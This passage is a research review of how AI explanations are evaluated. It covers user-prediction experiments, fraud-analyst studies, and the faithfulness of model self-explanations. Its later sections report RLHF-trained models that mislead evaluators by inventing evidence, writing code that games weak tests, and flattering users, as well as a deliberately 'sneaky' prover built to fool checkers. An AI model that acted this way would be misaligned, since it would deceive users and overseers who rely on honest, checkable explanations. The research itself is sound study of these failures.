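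The averages don't show how sharply participants differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines. The other 28 fell short of that score despite having the same explanations, and many stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15. Misplaced colour seems to have stopped people from working out the rule at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

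Of the 23 people who predicted well, only 12 described the right rule. Nine described a different pattern and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to match shapes to answers without forming a clear idea of the rule, or they may have found a wiggly line hard to put into words. A researcher who asked people to state the rule would have concluded that these 11 did not understand the AI, even though their forward simulation scores suggested that they understood it well.

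Self-ratings fell more slowly than performance. The share of people who agreed they understood the AI fell from 59% with fully correct explanations to 40% and 37% in the two lowest groups. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when explanations were fully correct, with correlations between .28 and .43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero.

In the two lowest groups, scores varied only slightly more than they would by luck, so there was little for the ratings to predict. If everyone guessed on 20 lines, the standard deviation would be about 11 points, and the actual figures were 13.1 and 12.5. The 85% group is better evidence that ratings are a poor guide, because its scores varied much more (17.9 points) and most correlations between ratings and scores were still near zero. With 51 people, though, each of those correlations is uncertain by nearly .3 in either direction.

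The experiment also had no group without coloured lines, so it can't show whether a 70% correct explanation is better or worse than none. It does show that a higher correctness score doesn't always improve understanding by a matching amount. Baer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Colin and colleagues, which found no clear link between computed scores and people's predictions when people learned from real explanations of image classifiers.

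### Fraud analysts under more realistic conditions

Even someone who can predict an AI perfectly may not decide better with it. A loan officer needs to know when the AI's score is wrong, which is different from knowing what the score will be. Buçinca and colleagues' participants predicted the AI equally well with examples and ingredient lists but caught more of its mistakes with examples. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the simulated AI was never wrong, so the experiment could not test whether participants would catch mistakes.

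*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many experiments ask crowd workers to make decisions they would never face, such as whom to admit to college. People with no stake in a task put in less effort, so they may not behave as the real users would.

Two studies of fraud review had the same three professional analysts review purchases from the same online retailer. The later study removed some of the earlier one's simplifications, so comparing the two shows whether a simplified task gives the same results as a more realistic one. Neither study measured how well the analysts understood the AI, so they can't show whether understanding improves decisions.

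The retailer's AI gives every purchase a risk score. It automatically approves low-risk purchases and declines high-risk ones, and analysts review the rest. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts worked first with only the details of the purchase, then with the AI's score added, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six facts that most affected the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. Three standard methods produced these lists.

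The analysts were right on 62% of purchases with the details alone, 51% when they also saw the score, and between 57% and 60% when they had an explanation too. The score cut their time per purchase from 60 seconds to about 45, but it appeared to make their decisions less accurate. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, although the paper on the later study describes it as if it were.

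Three years later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the exercise with these changes:

| | Earlier study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent purchases | 50% | 15%, the real share |
| What analysts could do | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
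| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and related error rates | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Empty explanations for comparison | None | Random facts, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

The measure of correctness matters because mistakes have different costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs a shop $300, including refunds, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. They also estimated that a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one. Wrongly declining a $100 purchase carries a 50% chance of losing that sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, so the expected loss is 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally. With 15% of purchases fraudulent, an analyst who approved everything would miss every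 fraud but still be right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition.

| What analysts saw | Money lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| With the AI's score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With score and real explanation (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 s | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% |
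| With score and random facts | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

This time the score made analysts more accurate, mainly because they declined fewer honest customers. It did not reliably reduce the money lost, because they missed about as much fraud as before. Explanations brought no reliable improvement over the score alone, and two of the three methods slowed analysts down by 14 to 16 seconds. (The times include ten minutes for each purchase passed to a senior analyst. Analysts passed on fewer when they had the score, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved.)

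Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one. The clearest reversal, however, is in the effect of the score, which seemed to lower accuracy in one study and raise it in the other. Neither study found that adding explanations to the score significantly improved accuracy.

The different share of fraud can't explain the reversal by itself. If the analysts in the later study had caught fraud and declined honest customers at the same rates, but half of the purchases had been fraudulent, they would have been right on about 65% with the details alone, 69% with the score, and 64% to 65% with a real explanation. The score would still have seemed to help. Chance may have contributed, since the earlier drop from 62% to 51% had a p-value of .08 and came from 200 purchases per condition. By the second study, the analysts also had more experience with such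 experiments and could pass on purchases they were unsure about.

The realistic fraud rate of 15% also left only about 75 frauds among the 500 purchases, too few to tell whether the drop in the share of frauds caught, from 49% without explanations to about 40% with them, was due to chance. Missed fraud is the most expensive mistake, so explanations could have done real harm that the study did not detect.

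The analysts' own opinions were more favourable. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the details alone and 24% with the score, and the figure rose by more than 10 points again with real explanations. They also thought they had better information. The order of the experiment may explain part of this, because they always saw the details alone first and the explanations last. But they were less confident with the random and irrelevant facts, which came at the very end, than with the real explanations, and they rated the information in those two conditions lower than with no explanation. Unlike many of the lay people who have rated empty explanations, these experts could tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but they decided no better with the sensible ones.

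A simplified task can still give useful evidence about real decisions. In a blog post, Chen and Talwalkar describe a study they designed with an expert on peer review, in which participants matched submitted papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by standard explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw no highlights. Highlights that marked similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's work, without trying to explain the AI, led to better decisions than standard highlights or none. The task was a substitute for the real one, but it closely resembled what conference organisers do.

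Results may also fail to carry over because explanations can help more in some tasks than in others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies, one on spotting fake hotel reviews and one on judging whether a text was positive or negative. It found that how much explanations could add to what people could already do differed substantially between the two tasks. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions about fake reviews. A developer who tested explanations on only one of the tasks could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

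### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

Researchers have recently used forward simulation to test the written rationales that language models give for their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make judgments such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other AI models then predicted each model's answer about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

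share of the gap closed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations reduced the predictors' error rate by 11% to 37%. A 30% reduction would mean, for example, that they were right 79% of the time instead of 70%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about how the model decides. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

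People may gain less from such explanations than AI models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers how GPT-4, a 2023 model, had answered a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. They predicted first without the model's explanation and then with it.

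Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The volunteers always saw the explanation second, so some of the added confidence may come from a second look, as in Cohen and colleagues' puzzles. The gain in accuracy is small enough to be chance. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the new question, but they could also mislead. One volunteer read that delivering mail was less dangerous than some other jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

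The effect ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 2, depending on how the researchers had altered the question. It also depended heavily on who was predicting. When Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two AI models, explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The comparison with people is rough because those averages cover explanations from three models, not just GPT-4. On the questions that people had also answered, the AI's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random yes-or-no guesses.

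This is a problem for a cheaper kind of test in which AI models replace human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) instructs a model to pretend to be a study participant, gives it five census records with the right answers, and asks it to judge a new one. The paper compares the simulated participants' ranking of the conditions with the ranking based on human averages. It cautions that the differences between the human averages were not all statistically significant, so an AI that reproduced the ranking might be reproducing chance differences.

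### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

A test can also overstate how well people understand an explanation if it asks only about what the explanation shows. *Explanation Navigator* included questions that the explanation could not answer and offered "cannot tell from this explanation" as a response. Its 316 online participants saw either a chart of the factors behind a credit applicant's score or a set of curves. Each curve showed how the score would change if one fact about the applicant changed and the others stayed the same.

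People who had only the factor chart answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. People who had the curves recognised 16.4%. In earlier interviews, all nine people wrongly used the shape of the curves to judge which fact mattered most to the current score. A steep curve shows that changing a fact would change the score a lot, not that the fact's current value had a large effect. Four people also took a negative bar on the factor chart to mean that raising that fact's value would raise the score. A loan officer who made this mistake could pass a test on reading the chart and then give an applicant bad advice.

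People also want to ask questions that the explanation cannot answer. When some participants could question a chatbot while looking at the explanations, 77.5% of their questions were of this kind. One version of the chatbot told them when the explanation could not answer their question, and another also showed them an explanation that did. On a later test without the chatbot, people who had used the second version recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about factor charts and 60.6% of those about curves. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to pick "cannot tell" more often.

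Participants whose chatbot only pointed out the limits of the factor chart recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 28.7% for people without a chatbot. They also gave the chart lower ratings for detail, although both groups saw the same chart.

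## What happens when AI systems are trained on people's approval of their explanations?

Training on human approval means adjusting an AI model to produce answers that people rate highly. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which many chatbot developers use. In the *Explanation Navigator* experiment, ratings fell when a chatbot pointed out a chart's limits. An AI system trained on ratings like these would score better by leaving out the limits of its explanations. Where ratings and accuracy already differ, this training can widen the gap, but researchers disagree about how often it does.

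### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write reasonable answers. It then has three steps:

1. People compare answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a paid rater or a user picks the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict those choices. It can then score any new answer without asking anyone.
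3. The developers adjust the first model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a bank uses one model to score loan applicants and trains a language model on raters' approval to explain its refusals. Raters compare two explanations of the same refusal. One cites the applicant's short credit history and high debts. The other says that the score depended mostly on a missing record and may be unreliable. The raters can't see how the scoring model calculated the score, or whether the applicant would have repaid, so they pick the more convincing explanation, probably the first. The reward model learns this preference, and the language model learns to write explanations like the first one, whatever the real reason for the refusal.

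In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and how highly the reward model scores it. Only the reward model's score directly affects training. The reward model reproduces the raters' weaknesses, such as missing subtle errors or favouring long and assertive answers, so the language model can raise its score without getting more answers right.

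### How much of a gain in approval is a gain in quality?

A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose that people's approval of an explanation is the sum of its quality and its persuasiveness, where persuasiveness covers everything that wins approval without making the explanation better. Suppose also that the two are independent and normally distributed. If a developer selects explanations for approval, the share of the gain that comes from quality is:

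share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of persuasiveness)

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 2, quality makes up 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 of each gain in approval, and persuasiveness makes up the rest. Both can win approval, but persuasiveness varies more, so it accounts for most of the difference between explanations that people like and those they don't.

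For example, suppose the language model writes 16 explanations and the developer keeps the one that people approve of most. Approval has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, and the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Approval therefore rises by about 3.95 points, of which 0.79 is quality and 3.16 is persuasiveness. Selecting directly for quality would have raised quality by 1.77 points, so selecting for approval achieves about 45% of the possible improvement. But a developer who looked only at approval would think the explanations had improved five times as much as they had.

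The most important assumption is independence. Good explanations may be more persuasive because they are clear, or less persuasive because they admit doubt. If the two are correlated, the formula becomes (variance of quality + covariance) / (variance of quality + variance of persuasiveness + 2 × covariance), and with the same standard deviations the share changes as follows:

| Correlation between quality and persuasiveness | Share of the gain that is quality |
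|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.25 |

In the last row, quality falls as approval rises. This can happen only if persuasiveness varies more than quality does.

Because the model assumes normal distributions, the share stays the same however strongly the developer selects. If a few explanations were extremely persuasive and none were extremely good, strong selection would mostly pick the persuasive ones, and the share would shrink towards zero. The model also treats training as a choice among explanations the AI already writes. Real training can lead the AI to find new ways of persuading people, which would make persuasiveness vary more than it did at the start.

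Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the training itself, assuming unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, though they note that real training has neither. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they show that the direction a behaviour shifts depends on its covariance with the learned reward among the original model's answers. In the simple model, the covariance with approval is 1 for quality and 4 for persuasiveness, so this approach also gives quality a fifth of the gain.

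### More approval, the same number of correct answers

Wen and colleagues tested for the gap with two tasks that have known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. They trained the reading model separately against two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and a general one built from people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests.

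They then paid 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. The freelancers could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
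|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Barely any | Barely any | Barely any |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After the AI was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer evaluating programs than before the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

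The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators believed. Its arguments consistently supported one answer, whereas the original model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the code passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

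The researchers also trained models on true correctness and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong answers than after approval-based training. On the reading task, the model got better at picking the right answer but not at arguing for it, and many evaluators said they were unsure. A developer who chose between models by approval might have rejected the more accurate one.

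### Did the set-up cause the result?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), inspected the code and found two problems with the reading task. First, the program cut each passage off after a few hundred words. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86% to 88% lacked enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually couldn't find the right answer. Second, the reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't have recognised the right answer.

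They re-ran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward. With the original settings, their model learned to give the same answer, "A" or "B", almost every time and to argue for it. They then used a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason step by step, and gave both models the full passages. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with its reward. When they went back to the shortened passages, it did little better than chance, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing.

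The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. When using the task-specific reward, they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters can't check a long document in a few minutes.

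Both sides could be right about the simple model. A reward model that never sees the passage can't respond to quality, so its approval depends entirely on persuasiveness. Wen and colleagues showed what training does under that condition, and Chandna and colleagues showed how much the results change when the judge has what it needs to check answers. The original reading results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading, but the programming result is stronger. The program also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task, though they did not re-run it.

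### Plausible explanations that mislead about the model

A correct answer can also come with an explanation that gives people the wrong idea about the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, because most Moroccans are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

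To measure how often this happens, the researchers collected explanations from GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 for yes-or-no questions such as this one. An AI wrote related questions, people worked out which answer the explanation implied, and the researchers compared that with the model's real answer. The two matched about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test also distinguished good explanations from bad ones, with a match rate of 83% when the models explained their real answers and 38% when they had to justify answers they hadn't chosen.

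Other people rated how plausible the explanations were. Raters agreed moderately with one another (.388), but their ratings had essentially no correlation (.012) with how well an explanation predicted the model's behavior. The prediction scores were noisy because each explanation came with at most ten related questions. But correcting for noise would raise the correlation only to about .03, even if only half of the variation in prediction scores and about 39% of the variation in plausibility ratings were real.

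Chen and colleagues concluded that training on approval may not make explanations better at showing how a model behaves. They inferred this from the correlation and did not train a model to test it. Their conclusion fits the simple model. If quality means how well an explanation predicts the AI, and is unrelated to people's approval, then selecting for approval will not change quality.

Later work has found mixed results on how useful the explanations are. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested helped other AI models, but the result doesn't show whether people would prefer informative explanations. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's study became more confident but hardly more accurate. For the AI judges in that study, explanations written before the answer were no more useful than those written afterwards, as Chen and colleagues had also found.

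### Agreeable answers and confident ones

Training AI systems on people's choices between answers might reward some kinds of persuasiveness, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people when an honest answer would correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had collected to train its models. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

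The team then wrote out 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with them to answers that corrected them. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of each agreeing answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, which made these answers very persuasive. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare correction gave no reasons. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

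More training did not always increase sycophancy. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so its earlier training must have contributed.

Answers can also win approval by sounding confident. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people preferred more assertive answers, and that assertiveness skewed their judgments of whether an answer contained errors. The paper gives preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive.

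In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI then labelled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly. It also gave some participants an explanation that defended the label whether or not it was right. Everyone could then change their ratings. For news headlines, a wrong label with an explanation increased belief in false headlines, and doubt about true ones, more than a wrong label alone. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not necessarily protect people, but participants found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't support the conclusion.

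If wrong explanations were generally more persuasive, the correlation in the simple model would be negative, and selecting for approval could lower quality. This experiment doesn't show that they are, since honest explanations may have changed fewer minds because many people's first ratings were already right. The researchers also created the deceptive explanations on purpose, which differs from training on approval. Marusich and colleagues found that people did not follow a model more when it was instructed to be persuasive than when it gave a plain explanation.

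### An update that users liked

The clearest case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

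The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

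In the experiments, paid raters judge answers to someone else's question, often under instructions to reward accuracy, whereas users judge answers about themselves. Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence from the reading task but accept that optimising for users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

### Newer models and newer judges

Models from 2025 and 2026 are still sycophantic, though some only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages designed to get them to agree with a doubtful claim. The models agreed when they should have objected in 0.18% to 47.88% of their answers, depending on the model. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3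 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. The profile is added after training, so developers can bring out sycophancy without changing the reward.

The same study also weakens the claim that raters simply like agreement. In three sets of human comparisons, the researchers measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a set gathered from five countries to study differences in values. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right, and agreeing with a correct user is not sycophancy. But for mistaken claims about morals and relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country data. So what a model learns from approval depends heavily on who gives it and what they are asked.

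Some developers now use an AI judge in place of human raters, and the judge's instructions can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on 20 such sets of criteria, and on 20 sets that valued the opposite. After 1,000 steps, training on the first group led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the second. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, but it was still small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause it. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

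Two other findings come from studies that did not train models on approval. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues found 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, this validation changed how responsible participants felt and how willing they were to repair a conflict, yet they still preferred the AI that gave it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) examines training for a warm style. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, this training raised error rates by 10 to 30 points, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when users sounded sad.

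Wen and colleagues trained a model on people's approval and then had people judge whether its explanations were right. None of these newer studies did this with a current model. They show that models still give agreeable answers and that people like them, but not whether models have also become better at defending wrong answers.

### Training explanations that a weaker checker can verify

One remedy is to reward an explanation for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in turn:

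- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- A "helpful" prover earned its reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
- A "sneaky" prover earned its reward for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

The sneaky prover finds the verifier's weak points, and the verifier then learns to catch those tricks. Without the sneaky prover, the helpful prover could learn to produce whatever the verifier happened to rate highly. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model that is better at fooling people, which a developer would have to keep out of use.

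A model that has to write for a weak checker may solve fewer problems, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by keeping the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second one to translate its solutions into a checkable form. This made solutions easier to check without lowering accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work. The verifier also has to learn from problems with known answers, so it is not obvious how to train one for a question such as why an AI refused a loan.

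### Better-equipped raters

Giving raters tools or time should reduce the effect of persuasiveness. In the simple model, if raters could check enough facts to halve its standard deviation from 2 to 1, the share of each gain that comes from quality would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The best evidence is indirect. When Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model and the language model the full passage, along with their other changes, training raised accuracy from chance to 72%. That study gave the extra information to an automated judge, though, and people with the passage and three minutes still approved most of the wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' trained model.

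In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters classified single sentences as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, with help from web searches or an AI fact-checking assistant. Rating one sentence at a time leaves less room for a good overall impression to sway the rating, but an assistant's mistakes could also mislead raters.

Raters may also need to find out when they were wrong. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned to rely less on an unreliable assistant only when they were shown the right answers. Without those answers, people who had at first disagreed more often with the unhelpful assistant still relied on it as much in later rounds. Raters who compare explanations without ever learning which were true lack the same feedback.

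A developer can also correct the reward. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it, and the answers selected using these scores were less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward that is optimal under their assumptions, but they have not tested it in training.

### Rewarding explanations for what people can do with them

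Since plausibility does not predict how well an explanation describes a model, Chen and colleagues suggested training models with a reward for explanations that let a reader, or an AI standing in for one, predict the model's answers to related questions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes an objective of this kind and notes that a predictable model isn't necessarily a good one. For example, a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb" would be easy to predict, and its explanation would be useful because it would show where the model refuses too much or too little.

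Early results on training models to explain themselves are discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five AI models of different strengths predicted the behaviour of two others, with and without seeing those two models' explanations. The explanations did not help before the training. Afterwards, they helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. An unreliable hint can still help a predictor with little idea of the answer, but a strong predictor does better to ignore it. A developer who used a weak model to score explanations could therefore reward ones that mislead better-informed readers.

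The most direct approach would be to reward explanations that lead people to correct decisions. This would be expensive, since every score would need a person and a case with a known answer. It would also not guarantee faithful explanations, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system of random highlights would earn a high reward.

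## What are user ratings good for?

User ratings may help show whether people will use an aid, which matters because people can often ignore one at work. Most experiments that compare explanations don't measure this, since they show people an explanation for every decision. But training AI on people's approval can reward persuasive explanations over good ones.

### Use multiplied by benefit

Suppose a bank is choosing between two aids for its loan officers, who are free to ignore either one.

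| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Points added to accuracy when officers use it | 2 | 5 |
| Share of cases in which they use it | 80% | 30% |
| Overall gain in accuracy | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points |

Aid B would improve accuracy much more than Aid A in an experiment, but it improves accuracy slightly less at the bank. It would do better than Aid A there if officers used it in more than 32% of cases. Raising its use from 30% to 40% of cases would add as much accuracy as raising its benefit when used from 5 points to about 6.7.

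A usage rate of 30% is realistic. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) pooled trials of software that gave clinicians advice about individual patients, advice they were free to ignore. On average, clinicians used the software on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have. Only 55 of the 443 otherwise eligible studies reported this figure, and the researchers suspect that actual use is lower.

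The example assumes that an aid helps equally in every case, but people may turn to it when they need it most. Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, studied a website that suggested diagnoses to junior doctors in four British children's units. The doctors consulted it only when they were unsure. In the 104 cases it could compare, an expert panel judged 45.2% of the doctors' assessments unsafe before they saw the suggestions and 32.7% afterwards.

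The doctors tried to open the site in 595 of 6,903 assessments, but read its advice in only 177, largely because of technical problems. If the benefit was the same each time, the site prevented about 22 unsafe assessments, and would have prevented about 74 if it had worked whenever a doctor wanted it. (Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time.)

### Do people keep using the aids they like?

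Satisfaction predicts whether people say they will keep using a system. *A meta-analysis of the quantitative studies in continuance intention* (Franque, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) found it among the best predictors across 115 studies of information systems in general. *Re-examining post-acceptance model of information systems continuance* (Anubhav, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the link with data from 84,343 people and found that enjoyment had a larger effect than trust.

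Both analyses are about intentions. People usually rate their satisfaction and their intentions in the same questionnaire, so one good impression can raise both ratings. Satisfaction seems less closely linked to actual use. *Developing a theoretical model and questionnaire survey instrument to measure the success*, a study of electronic records in aged care, cites a review that found a consistently weak relationship between use and satisfaction across 26 studies. In the aged-care study itself, people who used the system more were less satisfied with it.

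The most useful medical example is a comparison of two decision aids at the Mayo Clinic in the US. One helps doctors and patients discuss statins, which lower cholesterol, and the other helps them choose a diabetes drug. Earlier randomised trials had found that both improved patients' knowledge. Ballard, Kessler and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring differences in the use of the statin choice decision aid*, surveyed the clinic's primary care clinicians and checked a year of computer logs.

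| | Statin aid | Diabetes aid |
|---|---|---|
| Users who found it very useful | 56% | 30% |
| Clinicians who opened it at least once | 51% | 9% |
| Times opened in the year | 1,970 | 33 |

Clinicians used the statin aid, which had better ratings, far more than the diabetes aid. However, 42% of those surveyed were unfamiliar with the diabetes aid, compared with 7% for the statin aid, which could explain much of the gap in use. Two aids are also too few to show how closely ratings and use are related.

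Ratings and use also rose together for a tool that helps remove mistaken penicillin allergies from patients' records. According to *Developing and disseminating an electronic penicillin allergy de-labelling tool*, the share of users who rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 73.1% to 100% after a revision, and average monthly use rose from 41.3 to 98.6. The team was also trying to spread the tool, so some of the extra use may have come from publicity.

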